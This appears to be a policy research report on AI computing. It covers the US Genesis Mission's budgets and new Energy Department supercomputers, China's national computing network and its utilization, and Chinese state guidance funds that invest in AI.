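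Data is probably the most valuable thing a frontier developer could get from Genesis. The laboratories have decades of measurements from reactors and particle accelerators that, unlike public web text, are not available to every developer. If companies could train their general models on the laboratories' unpublished data, the government would be subsidizing them without paying them anything. IFP warns against partnerships that simply give funds, data or expertise to industry, and recommends systems that let each partner see only part of a dataset.

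### The dispute over research money

Critics object to money moving within the Energy Department and to the much larger cuts the administration has proposed across science. The best evidence of the internal movement is the department's budget paper *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, which covers the program that runs the laboratories' open supercomputers and funds the mathematics behind them. For 2027 the department proposed cutting computer science research by 40%, from $85.4 million to $50.8 million, and applied mathematics by 22%, from $75.4 million to $58.8 million. It attributed the overall decrease in research to "the transition of some efforts to the Department-wide AI initiative."

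The budget request would raise spending on partnerships with other sciences by 38% and on advanced computing technology, including quantum computing, by 18%. The whole program would shrink by only 1%. The proposal would keep funding computing research but move money from long-term work on algorithms toward AI and quantum projects.

The proposed cuts elsewhere are deeper. The table compares the president's request for the department's Office of Science with the House committee's bill. Most of the figures come from AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026).

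| Area | President's request for 2027 | House committee bill |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science as a whole | −15% | +1% |
| Biological and environmental research | −54% | −6% |
| High-energy physics, research only | −17% | −1% |
| Nuclear physics, research only | −17% | −6% |
| Advanced scientific computing | −1% | +5% |

The president asked for $7.1 billion for the Office of Science, about $1.3 billion less than in 2026, and $1.2 billion for a new office to run Genesis. (FedScoop put the cut at 13%, presumably from a different baseline.) The administration did not present this as a swap, but the new office's funding would have nearly equaled the cut to the Office of Science. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary* instead gives the Office of Science $8.525 billion, $125 million more than in 2026. The House would also keep atmospheric research, for which the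 president requested nothing.

Outside the department, the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden science official, who welcomed the Genesis competition but worried about the proposed cut. He argued that the foundation had supported much of the research that led to modern AI, and that future advances might come from biologists or mathematicians as well as AI specialists. The proposed cut is about 16 times the $293 million competition, so Genesis could hardly have replaced the lost work.

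In November Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, as Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Part of the disagreement is about what counts as diversion. The department can reasonably say that a Genesis award for fusion is still money for fusion. However, the budget paper shows that the department planned to move some core computing research into its AI initiative. Genesis can't be blamed for every proposed cut, since the administration had also sought a smaller science budget for 2026, before the program existed.

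Even when Congress protects a research program's funding, scientists may not receive all of it. In May, AIP reported on a letter from the American Association for the Advancement of Science that described a 59% fall in the National Science Foundation's spending between 2025 and 2026, although the agency's budget had barely changed.

### What Congress has approved

The $1.2 billion request was for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, the office would manage Genesis and support several AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Congress gave the office no money in 2026. The published justification is only a few pages long and does not split the money among machines, buildings and running costs.

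The department has also struggled to say how much funding it needs in total. In FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026), its chief of staff, Carl Coe, said it was hard to define "exactly how much it is we need." He added that the department really needed to settle the later years.

The House appropriations committee objected partly to this vagueness. It proposed $60 million for the Equinox and Lux supercomputers, a twentieth of what the president had requested for those two and the much larger Solstice. It refused money for any further AI machines until it better understood the infrastructure, operations and future costs. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported that the committee supported Genesis but wanted more detail. That request seems fair, because a supercomputer commits the government to years of spending on electricity, maintenance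 and staff.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on November 12. Wilkinson reported that it would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices. That ceiling is not comparable to the House's $60 million for two machines, because it applies to related work in general, which may include research that the offices already fund.

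Neither bill is law. A stopgap law funds the department at 2026 levels until midnight on December 11, and agencies normally cannot start new programs under such laws. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having." In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said the mission also needed a bipartisan law to survive political change. Without such a law, a future president could end Genesis as easily as Trump created it.

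### The new supercomputers

The department announced most of its new machines in October 2025, a month before the executive order. It had announced Doudna, at Lawrence Berkeley, in May. The dates below are the announced ones.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Date | Cost and financing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | About 10,000 AMD MI355X | Early 2026 | Public-private partnership; more than $1 billion together with Discovery |
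| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | 2028 | Ordinary government procurement |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 2026 | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle; cost undisclosed |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin, originally Blackwell | None given | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle; cost undisclosed |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Late 2026 | Ordinary government procurement |
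| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | From 2027 | Reportedly about $370 million for both |

The $1 billion for Oak Ridge's two machines includes both public and private investment, according to AMD, as cited in Bloomberg Government's *AMD’s AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025). Discovery probably accounts for most of the public money, since Frontier, the machine it will outperform, cost about $600 million by itself.

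Discovery and Doudna have the most secure funding of the projects. The department planned both upgrades before Genesis, and its 2027 request would fund them in line with the cost and schedule it has formally approved. They will serve simulation as well as AI. The two Los Alamos systems, Mission and Vision, belong to the weapons side of the department. Mission is for classified work on the nuclear stockpile, and Vision is for unclassified science.

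Lux and Equinox are smaller machines for AI. The Oak Ridge laboratory (ORNL) intends Lux for training and running large models, and the department expects researchers in fusion, materials and other fields to use it. In its spring 2026 budget request, the department still described the deployment of multiple AI supercomputers as work for 2027.

The plans for Solstice have changed the most and are the least certain. The department first announced the machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the plan later changed to 100,000 of the next generation, Vera Rubin. That should make Solstice considerably faster, but it suggests that installation was still some way off. Lockwood notes that it is unclear who is paying for Solstice or where it will be located. The House bill would give it no money in 2027.

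Argonne's agreement with Nvidia included three other machines. According to AIP, Minerva and Tara will focus on AI prediction, and Janus will help train people to use AI and supercomputers.

### How the partnerships work

Under ordinary procurement, Congress appropriates money, companies compete for a contract, and the winner builds a machine to the laboratory's specifications. The government usually owns or leases it and decides who can use it. The process can take five years or more, and by then the AI chips available at the start are long out of date.

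The new model is meant to shorten the wait to months. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) says the government and private partners both invest, then share the computing power and infrastructure. Lux was the first example. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, citing Reuters, says the laboratory hosts the machine, the companies pay for the hardware and software, and both sides use it. It describes Discovery the same way, which appears to be a mistake, because the department says it is buying Discovery in the traditional way.

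The arrangement makes sense for both sides. A national laboratory has land, a large power connection and staff who can run supercomputers. A chip company or cloud provider can get hardware faster than a government buyer can, but needs somewhere to put it. The company also gains a prestigious customer and thousands of scientists who will learn to use its products.

### Who owns the machines?

The department has not disclosed who owns Lux, Equinox or Solstice, and neither the announcements nor the budget papers contain ownership terms. A few details suggest that companies own at least the smaller two.

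Lockwood thinks that Lux and Equinox are Oracle "dedicated regions", which are cloud equipment that Oracle installs in a customer's building, owns and manages, and charges the customer to use. The House's $60 million fits this explanation. Colossus's hardware cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price, the roughly 20,000 chips in Lux and Equinox would cost $700 million. The House committee seems to have been paying to operate the machines, or to use them for a year, rather than to buy them.

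The budget request is unclear about whether the government would buy the supercomputers itself. The department wrote that the $1.2 billion would support "the acquisition of supercomputers," but elsewhere in the request it described the money as paying for operations and infrastructure improvements. At Colossus's price per chip, Solstice alone would cost $3.5 billion, and newer chips are more expensive, so the full request could have paid for at most about a third of the hardware. Either the companies would pay the rest, or the government would pay over several years, which would explain the House's concern about future costs.

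How to classify the program depends partly on who owns the machines, who pays for them and who can use them. If Oracle owns them and rents time to the department, the government is buying a service. If the government pays for hardware that a company can use for its own business, it is subsidizing that company's computing. Neither arrangement would count as direct sponsorship of frontier AI unless the company or one of its customers used its share to develop frontier models. This is plausible because Oracle is one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing.

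### Who can use them?

Scientists from universities, laboratories and companies can apply for time on the department's existing open supercomputers, and reviewers judge the proposals on merit. INCITE, the largest program for allocating this time, distributes up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora. Researchers who publish their results pay nothing, while a company that wants to keep its results private normally pays the full cost. This system would continue under the 2027 budget request, and Discovery and Doudna will probably follow similar rules.

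The weapons laboratories decide who uses classified machines such as El Capitan and Mission, and outside scientists have little or no access.

The department has promised scientists access to the partnership machines, such as Solstice, but has not disclosed how much time the companies will get. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) refers only to "shared investments and shared computing power." It is also not public whether the companies can resell their share, whether the government can take it back in an emergency, or whether a company's work must have any connection to science. Oracle's agreement also gave the department immediate use of other Nvidia chips in its cloud, without a published price or quantity.

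The department could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing an allocation table for each machine, as it already does in effect for INCITE. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether Solstice is mainly for public research or commercial use.

### Solstice beside private clusters

Solstice would have 100,000 chips, half as many as Colossus had in March 2025, although each would be much faster. The largest private sites planned for 2026 are several times bigger. Plans for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, called for about 400,000 Blackwell-generation chips and 1.2 gigawatts of power. xAI planned about 550,000 chips and more than a gigawatt for Colossus 2 in Memphis. These were the builders' targets, and sites of this size often open in stages.

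The department has not said how much power Solstice will need. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so 100,000 would fill about 1,390 racks. If a Vera Rubin rack draws around 200 kilowatts, the machine would need roughly 280 megawatts before cooling. That is less than a quarter of the power planned for Abilene, but about seven times what Aurora, Argonne's current flagship, draws on the Linpack test. Finding that much electricity may be as hard as finding the money, and could explain why nobody has named a site.

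Counting chips exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a Vera Rubin chip does more work than a Blackwell. Even if each Vera Rubin does the work of two Blackwells, Solstice would have half the capacity planned for Abilene. IFP notes that industry has invested more than $100 billion in new data centers, and suggests that the department consider whether it would be more useful as a coordinator than as a competitor in computing.

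Solstice would nevertheless change what the government could do. The department said that it and Equinox would let researchers "develop and train new frontier models and reasoning models for open science." Even with the original Blackwell chips, which reach about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, Solstice would have a peak of 250 exaflops. Running at 40% of that for 90 days, it could complete:

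0.4 × (2.5 × 10²⁰) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 22 times the compute of the 2024 Llama example. Training compute usually grows by a factor of 16 to 25 over two years, so such a run would be roughly on trend for a leading model in 2026. El Capitan, with less than a fifth of the capacity, could not complete it in a reasonable time.

Solstice is therefore the only machine in the program with enough computing power for the government to train its own frontier model. The department would need the whole machine for three months, including any share it has promised to the companies, as well as the staff and data to train the model. It would also have to start soon, because at the current rate of growth a frontier model will need four or five times as much computing a year later.

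## How does China's national computing network work?

China's national computing network links data centers with many owners through common rules, monitoring systems and fast lines. It is meant to get more out of China's existing hardware by sending work to underused centers, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). By mid-2026 the government could monitor more than half of the country's AI computing capacity. Operators seem to move only a small part of the work between regions, and nobody can use the network as a single machine to train a frontier model.

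### The hubs and their owners

The East Data, West Computing project has eight hubs, which contain ten clusters of data centers. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) maps these clusters. Zhangjiakou serves Beijing, Wuhu and a second Yangtze cluster serve the Shanghai area, and Shaoguan serves Guangdong. Tianfu and Chongqing are in the southwest. The other four are Gui'an in Guizhou, Qingyang in Gansu, Zhongwei in Ningxia and Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

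In March 2026 the hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity. Most of the country's capacity is outside the west, because three of the hubs are on or near the east coast. *Making 500 AI Computing Centers "Useful and Profitable"* (Guo, 2026) reports that the eastern provinces had 55.9% of capacity and the western provinces 32.6% at the end of June. Their estimated shares of demand were 74% and 11%. The west's share of capacity was therefore about three times its share of demand, but less computing has moved there than the project's name suggests.

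The state-owned carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom have built in most of the hubs. Private companies have also invested, including Alibaba in Zhangjiakou, Tencent in Guizhou and Ningxia, and ByteDance in Wuhu. Guo estimates that the three carriers have 28% of the market, public cloud companies such as Alibaba 25%, and independent computing providers 22%. The remaining quarter would belong to the fourth group, platforms owned by local governments. If so, the state controls about half of the market, a much larger share than in the United States, but divided among many owners with different customers and budgets.

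### One job, from registration to result

A start-up in Shenzhen recently trained a large model on machines in Guizhou, about 900 kilometers away, because the city's own AI computing was scarce and scattered. Shenzhen's municipal platform, which draws on more than 130 pools of computing around the country, matched the start-up with the machines. *Research Report on Intelligent Computing Services* (2026), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, describes the case but does not give the size of the job.

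The industry ministry wants such jobs to follow a standard procedure. Its *Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection*, from May 2025, set targets of establishing common standards, identifiers and rules by 2026 and connecting nearly all "public" computing by 2028. Public computing appears to mean capacity that owners offer to outside customers, so a company's private training cluster could stay outside the system. A later official document, the *Construction Plan for National Computing Interconnection Nodes*, sets out the steps of the procedure.

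First, the owner of a data center registers its capacity with a regional node and receives a unique identifier. The identifier works somewhat like a web address and encodes the machines' owner, location and type. The regional node files the identifier with a national node. A gateway at the data center then reports how the machines are being used, so that the node can track what capacity is free.

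Providers usually charge by the card-hour, meaning one AI chip for one hour, though some now charge by the token. The ministry's plan calls for common rules on measuring, pricing and trading computing, but contains no national price list. Computing is hard to measure because an hour on a weak chip is worth much less than an hour on a strong one. In September 2026, Ningxia's computing platform began testing two draft standards for measuring capacity and efficiency, according to Eastmoney's *Ningxia Computing Platform Joins the National Network* (2026).

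The customer then submits a request, and the node searches for suitable machines and a network route to them. Shenzhen's platform weighs location, chip specifications, performance, cost and network conditions. If the customer accepts an offer, the data travel to the chosen center, the job runs there, and the results come back. The center's owner operates the machines throughout. Licensed resellers, such as cloud companies and the carriers, can also use the node to find capacity for their own customers.

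### Why training can travel and urgent inference cannot

Zhang Xianghong, who heads a national working group on data infrastructure standards, compares remote surgery to an ambulance that needs the emergency lane, and model training and film rendering to delivery trucks that can queue (Wang and Wu, 2026, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*). Wang and Wu also report that an AI system at a hospital in Hubei gives a first reading of a CT scan in under 10 seconds.

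Training suits distant machines because the data need to move only once and no user is waiting for an answer. The 15 trillion tokens in the Llama example would be roughly 60 terabytes of plain text. A line carrying one gigabit a second could move them in five and a half days, while training takes weeks or months.

The cost of the line matters more than the delay. Hanso reports that a one-gigabit private line from west to east cost about 160,000 yuan a month and could make up 75% of the total cost of some tasks, which would cancel out the savings from cheap western electricity. In June 2026, China Securities Journal (2026) reported that annual rents had since fallen from more than a million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000.

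How far away a data center can be for inference depends on the task. Huanqiu, a state-run news site, reports that signals between the eight hubs now take about 20 milliseconds or less, but according to Guo, the delay from some regions to Shanghai reaches 100 milliseconds. That would be far too long for controlling a vehicle or playing a fast game over the internet, but would barely matter for a chatbot, which takes several seconds to write its answer anyway. Delays therefore seem to rule out western centers for only some kinds of inference, though Chinese commentators often say they rule out inference in general.

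Training can also wait for a windy or sunny day, when electricity is cheap, but it rarely does. An energy specialist told China Securities Journal in July that most clusters still draw power as a fixed load, partly because the markets that would reward flexibility are immature. Chips also lose value quickly, so owners are probably reluctant to pause them when the loss may exceed what they save on electricity.

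### Two agencies and their platforms

Several national platforms do overlapping parts of this work.

| Platform | Authority | What it does | Latest reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and dispatch test platform | National Data Administration | Tracks AI capacity and tests dispatch | 1.45 million petaflops monitored, August 2026 |
| China Computing Platform | Industry ministry | Links provincial platforms and runs an online market | All 31 provinces and over 10,000 registered companies, September 2026 |
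| Interconnection nodes | Industry ministry | Issue identifiers and match customers with providers | 17 regional nodes approved by June 2026 |
| National Supercomputing Internet | Science ministry | Sells time at supercomputing and AI centers | 250,000 AI chips, August 2026 |

The data administration, which belongs to the state planning agency, leads the East Data, West Computing project. The project's test platform is at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen. Deng Qing, who directs computing network work there, told Wang and Wu that the monitoring system was the "eyes" of the network and that efficient scheduling was impossible without it. The monitoring system covers all ten clusters and some places outside the hubs.

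The industry ministry regulates telecommunications, so it approaches the same problem through carriers, identifiers and market rules. Ten provinces connected to its China Computing Platform in August 2025, including wealthy ones with heavy demand, such as Shanghai and Zhejiang, and ones with abundant energy, such as Ningxia and Xinjiang. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) gives a goal of connecting all 31 by 2028. *China Achieves Integrated Monitoring of Computing Power* (Zhou, 2026) reports that all 31 had connected by September 2026, two years early. The number of companies registered on the platform grew from about 1,000 to more than 10,000 in the same period.

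The two systems meet at the local level. In Shanghai, the city's data bureau has a monitoring and dispatch platform, and the telecom regulator has an interconnection platform for the Yangtze delta. The Shanghai data bureau and telecom regulator (2026) jointly called on computing providers to connect to both platforms and report their capacity. The national platforms have also begun to connect. On August 28, more than 20 dispatch operators joined the data administration's test platform, according to Yicai's *More Than 20 Dispatch Operators Join the National Computing Network* (2026). Lei's *Breaking Down Computing Silos* (2026) lists the cloud businesses of China Mobile and China Telecom among them. The National Supercomputing Internet joined the same day with its 250,000 chips, according to TMTPost's *National Supercomputing Internet Joins Test Platform* (2026).

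China's industry ministry and data administration do not yet agree on how much computing the country has. The ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of AI computing at the end of June 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *Nationwide Computing Monitoring in Place* (2026). The data administration counted 2,450 exaflops for the same month, according to Saige Dadao's *500 AI Computing Centers* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu. The difference of 265 exaflops is more than the entire capacity of Colossus in March 2025. The agencies may be using different definitions, but a national computing pool would need one shared inventory.

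Common technical standards are further along. By June 2026 the national committee for data standards had issued nine technical documents on the network, and Zhang says they largely establish the framework. The standards should let a platform recognize and manage machines with different owners and designs. It is much harder to write software that makes those machines do the same work equally well.

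### How much work does the network move?

Zhou's Xinhua report says that China has basically achieved "one network" for computing. The evidence supports this for monitoring, although even there coverage is incomplete. In March 2026, the Pengcheng system monitored 1.37 million petaflops, 72% of the national total. *1.4 Million PFLOPS Connected to the National Test Platform* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July it covered 1.4 million of 2.4 million petaflops, or 58%. The share fell because owners were installing new machines much faster than the platform could connect them.

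The platform can monitor a machine without having the right to send it work. For a job to run there, the machine's owner has to offer spare time, a customer has to want that type of chip, and both have to trust the platform to measure usage and handle payment. The official figures mostly count connected capacity and provide little information about jobs sent through the platform.

CAICT's *Research Report on the Architecture of the Computing Internet* (2026) concludes that China still had no nationwide service able to find and schedule computing from its more than 7,000 providers as of December 2025. According to the report, the industry ministry's identifier system covered 117 exaflops of computing capacity from 136 providers by then. That was about 7% of the official total for AI computing, assuming both figures use the same numerical precision.

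The three carriers' test networks had connected more than 60 exaflops from outside providers and had supplied a total of 16 million card-hours. Chinese customers used about 1.4 billion card-hours of AI computing in 2025, by another CAICT count, so the test networks' total was roughly 1% of a year's use. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would take 11 months to supply 16 million card-hours.

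Some platforms report more activity than others. The National Supercomputing Internet dispatched about 10 billion core-hours in 2024, according to Huanqiu, equivalent to more than a million processor cores running all year. The average user drew on about three centers. These figures are probably the strongest evidence that dispatch works, but core-hours measure the use of conventional processors, mainly for scientific computing. Guizhou's platform handled more than 10 billion yuan in trades in 2024, though this does not show how much of the work came from other provinces. A platform in Sichuan had connected 540 petaflops of China Mobile's capacity but had attracted only a little over ten customers.

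An executive at the company running the Supercomputing Internet's main node in Zhengzhou says in *Weaving One Network of Computing Power* (2026) that scheduling raised use across the network from under 50% to full load. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his claim covers only one network. *How to Solve Computing Shortage and Idleness* (2026), published in November by the newspaper Economic Daily, said that for the country as a whole, dispatch across regions was not yet truly working. It blamed network delays, the poor performance of mixed chips, and the lack of trusted systems for metering and settling payments between owners.

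### Idle machines and scarce chips

The most common estimate of use comes from CAICT. In 2025, China's AI centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. This estimate appears to cover only part of the country's capacity, though commentators often treat it as national. The official total in mid-2025 was 788 exaflops, equivalent to 788,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which could run for 6.9 billion card-hours in a year. Most chips in China are slower than an H100, so the true number of card-hours must be higher. CAICT's 3.8 billion therefore covers about half the capacity at most, and probably leaves out many clusters that large companies built for themselves.

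A second estimate, of less than 30%, measures something different from the first, though the two appear to agree. Huxiu's *Beware the Computing Bubble* (2026) attributes it to Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent's cloud business. He said that chips are busy about half the time on average and run at about 60% efficiency when busy, which multiplies to 30%. By these figures, China's AI computing is idle about half the time, not 70% idle as many people have concluded. The rest of the loss comes from software and networks that feed the chips too slowly, a problem in every country.

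Guancha's *China's Computing Surplus Is a False Problem* (2026) distinguishes five measures of utilization: racks with equipment installed, equipment switched on, the load on each chip, useful training work done, and computing sold. A center can do well on one and badly on another. The article also criticizes a J.P. Morgan report's claim that as many as 80% of Chinese data centers may be idle, because the claim mixes ordinary data centers with those built for AI.

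Nevertheless, there is good evidence of waste, mainly in smaller and local-government centers. Guo puts utilization at 25–45% in medium-sized state-owned and western centers, which have around 1,000 chips, compared with 60–85% in the best centers of that size. In the largest clusters, more than 70% of the rack space is full, but the servers are busy only 25–40% of the time. Centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips have more customers than they can serve, while most centers with lesser-known brands are idle. Hanso reports that in the first half of 2025, equipment filled only 34–41% of the racks in three inland clusters, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei. Big technology companies have since expanded in Qingyang and Zhongwei.

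Local incentives explain much of the waste. Saige Dadao writes that officials are judged on investment, racks and petaflops, while the companies that rent computing care about price and performance. An official can meet all three targets with a building that has no customers. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they find a client and install the equipment, which seems a better test of demand than the size of the building.

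At the same time, leading companies cannot get enough computing power. Alibaba's chief executive says that almost no chips in its cloud are idle. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, below its plan, because it could not buy enough chips. Economic Daily reports that a leading model developer stopped accepting new subscribers because its machines were near their limit. These companies need fast chips with mature software in large, well-connected clusters, so a half-empty center with 1,000 unfamiliar chips is of little use to them, even if the network helps them find it.

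### Mixed chips and the limits of pooling

Programs for Nvidia's chips generally rely on its CUDA software. Moving one to a chip from Huawei or a smaller Chinese brand can require engineers to rewrite and retune parts of the code. CAICT's April report lists the cost of this work among the main obstacles to sharing computing. For many customers, the national pool is therefore several pools, one for each type of chip. Skilled staff can help, as at a center that Economic Daily says raised its utilization above 80% after the chip maker sent engineers.

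Combining different chips in a single training run is harder still. Each chip processes a share of the text, and all of them must combine their corrections to the model before any can continue, so the fastest chips have to wait for the slowest. Guo says efficiency still drops sharply when owners link different kinds of chip. In its 2025 plan, the industry ministry nevertheless aims for clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 mixed chips that could train models with up to 10 trillion parameters.

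Distance creates a similar problem. For the same 400-billion-parameter model, one full set of corrections at 16 bits each takes up 800 gigabytes. A long-distance channel carrying 400 gigabits a second would need 16 seconds to send it one way. If 16,000 H100s each ran at 40% of their peak and processed 16 million tokens between exchanges, they would finish each step in about six seconds and then spend most of their time waiting for data. This is less of a problem inside a good cluster, where each chip typically has its own 400-gigabit connection.

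Engineers can train one model at a few sites, particularly if they are close together, by laying many channels side by side, compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often. According to CAICT's January report, Google is linking four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska for this purpose, while China's own efforts are short-distance trials. In one trial, China Telecom and Huawei worked over a distance on the order of 100 kilometers and cut the delay to 1.1 milliseconds. Fang Lei, a computing executive quoted in China Securities Journal, expects model developers to rent clusters from several providers and combine them over fast private lines. He thinks customers should organize this themselves, since they care most about the cost. None of these arrangements would allow 500 scattered centers to train a single model together.

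China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025 (Wang, 2026, *China Completed 42 Clusters of 10,000 Chips Last Year*). A cluster of 10,000 H100s could train the Llama example in about three and a half months, but it would need more than six years for the run that Solstice could finish in 90 days. If the Chinese government wanted to sponsor a frontier training run, it would therefore have to buy, build or requisition one of the very largest clusters, or a few close together. The national network could help indirectly by moving smaller jobs to other centers to free the best machines.

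### China's total and Solstice

The March figures from Pengcheng are enough to work out China's total:

1,370,000 petaflops ÷ 0.72 ≈ 1,900,000 petaflops = 1,900 exaflops

CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, puts China's official total for AI computing at 1.88 million petaflops (1,880 exaflops) at 16-bit precision. The advertised figure for Argonne's Solstice supercomputer is 5,000 exaflops. Taken at face value, these figures would give one American supercomputer more than two and a half times the AI computing capacity of all China.

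The two figures almost certainly use different precisions. Spreading 5,000 exaflops across Solstice's 100,000 chips gives 50 petaflops per chip, the speed Nvidia advertises for its Rubin chips in 4-bit arithmetic. Developers use that format mainly to run finished models. Nvidia's specifications give about 4 petaflops per chip at 16 bits, so the whole machine would probably reach about 400 exaflops at that precision. As a rough rule, a chip's speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, which would leave 1,250 exaflops, but Nvidia designed Rubin to be especially fast at 4 bits.

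| System | Advertised or official figure | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| All AI computing in China, March 2026 | 1,880 exaflops | 1,880 exaflops |
| Solstice, planned | 5,000 exaflops | About 400, and at most 1,250 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | About 200 exaflops | About 200 exaflops |
| Average Chinese AI center, June 2026 | None | About 4 exaflops |

China's total, which is already installed, is therefore nearly five times Solstice's likely capacity. Even so, Solstice would be far better for training a single model once built, because China's 2,185 exaflops in June were spread over more than 500 centers, averaging about 4 exaflops each, or 1% of Solstice's capacity.

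Differences in numerical precision also make it hard to compare older and newer Chinese figures. The 2023 plan implied a target of 105 exaflops of AI computing for 2025, and the official total at the end of that year was 1,590 exaflops, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Hanso gives the plan's overall target at 32-bit precision, while the recent totals use 16-bit precision, so part of the apparent fifteenfold overshoot comes from the change in precision. Computing power has still grown since then, with the industry ministry's total rising 177% in the year to June 2026.

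Comparing China with the whole United States makes more sense than comparing it with one machine. Guo puts the US share of the world's computing power at 68.9% at the end of 2025 and China's at 14.5%, almost five to one. Pilz and colleagues found about the same ratio among AI supercomputers in early 2025. Guo does not say whether his shares apply to 16-bit AI computing, but if they do, China's 1,590 exaflops would imply about 7,600 for the United States. Solstice would add only about 5% to that.

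## How does Chinese state money reach computing and AI companies?

Chinese state money reaches AI companies mainly through investment funds that buy shares and local subsidies that make computing cheaper. The central government set up its largest fund in the sector to invest in chips. The leading model developers relied on private capital until 2026, when state investors bought shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. State investors supplied about 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control of the company.

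### How a guidance fund works

A government guidance fund starts with state money, draws in other capital and invests according to policy aims. It is usually a limited partnership. The limited partners, such as a city's finance bureau or its state-owned companies, supply the money. The general partner or a hired manager picks the companies in return for an annual fee and a share of any profit. The limited partners commit a sum at the start and pay it in as the manager finds investments, so a fund's advertised size can be much larger than the cash it holds. At the end of 2024, the research firm Zero2IPO counted 2,178 such funds in China, with combined fundraising targets of 12.84 trillion yuan, and investors had committed about 7.7 trillion yuan.

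The city of Beijing set up a typical large fund in 2026 (Yao, 2026, *The Week in Industrial Funds*). Nine companies owned by the city and one of its districts founded the 22 billion yuan fund, and a subsidiary of the city's investment company manages it. It will last 15 years, longer than most private venture funds. The manager can buy shares directly or put money into smaller sub-funds, which are to total at least 5 billion yuan.

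Sub-funds are the usual way to draw in other capital. If a city puts 1 billion yuan into a parent fund that may supply at most a quarter of any sub-fund, the sub-funds could total 4 billion yuan. If they then provide half the money in the funding rounds they join, officials can attribute 8 billion yuan of investment to the original 1 billion.

That multiple is easy to exaggerate, because much of the added money may also be public. Wuhan's first municipal AI fund opened in June with 1 billion yuan from a city investment group, another city fund, and a provincial fund for humanoid robots. The provincial fund and the city can each count the other's money as capital they attracted, even though neither has brought in a private investor.

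Local governments have also tended to require fund managers to invest some multiple of the city's contribution in local companies. This suits mayors who want jobs and tax revenue, but it encourages dozens of cities to back the same industry. It is one reason the national computing network has half-empty data centers.

A fund gets its money back by selling its shares, either after the company lists on a stock exchange or to another investor. If neither happens by an agreed date, the company or its founder often has to buy the shares back with interest. The Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners estimated in 2024 that more than 80% of Chinese venture capital and private equity deals included a buyback clause of this kind. When founders are personally liable, the investment works somewhat like a loan, and a failed start-up can leave them in debt for years.

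If the founder cannot pay, the fund takes the loss. Its managers may then face an inquiry into whether they squandered state assets, which gives them a strong reason to prefer safe companies and to pursue founders in court. The State Council tried to change this in January 2025 by telling governments to judge a fund on its whole portfolio over its life, tolerate normal losses, and stop creating funds merely to attract factories. It also encouraged them to reduce or drop the local investment requirement. Managers will probably not trust the new tolerance until a few large failures have gone unpunished.

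### From the Finance Ministry to the National AI Fund

The largest central fund is the third phase of the Big Fund, which the government established in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan of registered capital, slightly more than the first two phases combined. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, the fund has 19 shareholders, including the Finance Ministry, the investment arm of China Development Bank, a Shanghai state investment group, and the large state-owned commercial banks.

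The ministry subscribed 60 billion yuan, or 17% of the total. The six largest state banks subscribed 114 billion yuan, about a third of the total, and expected to spread the payments over ten years. The rest came mostly from other state companies and local governments. The banks have to report the value of their stakes to shareholders and regulators, so the fund cannot just give money away, although it can accept lower or later returns than a private investor would.

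In January 2025 the Big Fund's third phase financed a separate AI fund. The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running* reports that the new fund has 60.06 billion yuan in capital and that its other backer is a management firm under a Shanghai state-asset manager. Huanqiu identifies the firm as Guozhitou. The Big Fund contributed 60 billion yuan and Guozhitou 60 million, a token stake of the kind fund managers commonly hold.

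The National AI Fund is therefore part of the 344 billion yuan, about 17% of it, not an addition to it. If each layer contributes in proportion, every 100 yuan that the AI fund invests includes about 17 from the Finance Ministry and 33 from the six banks. The money passes through two funds, each with its own managers and investment committee, before it reaches a start-up. The ministry can influence the strategy, but its officials are unlikely to choose individual companies.

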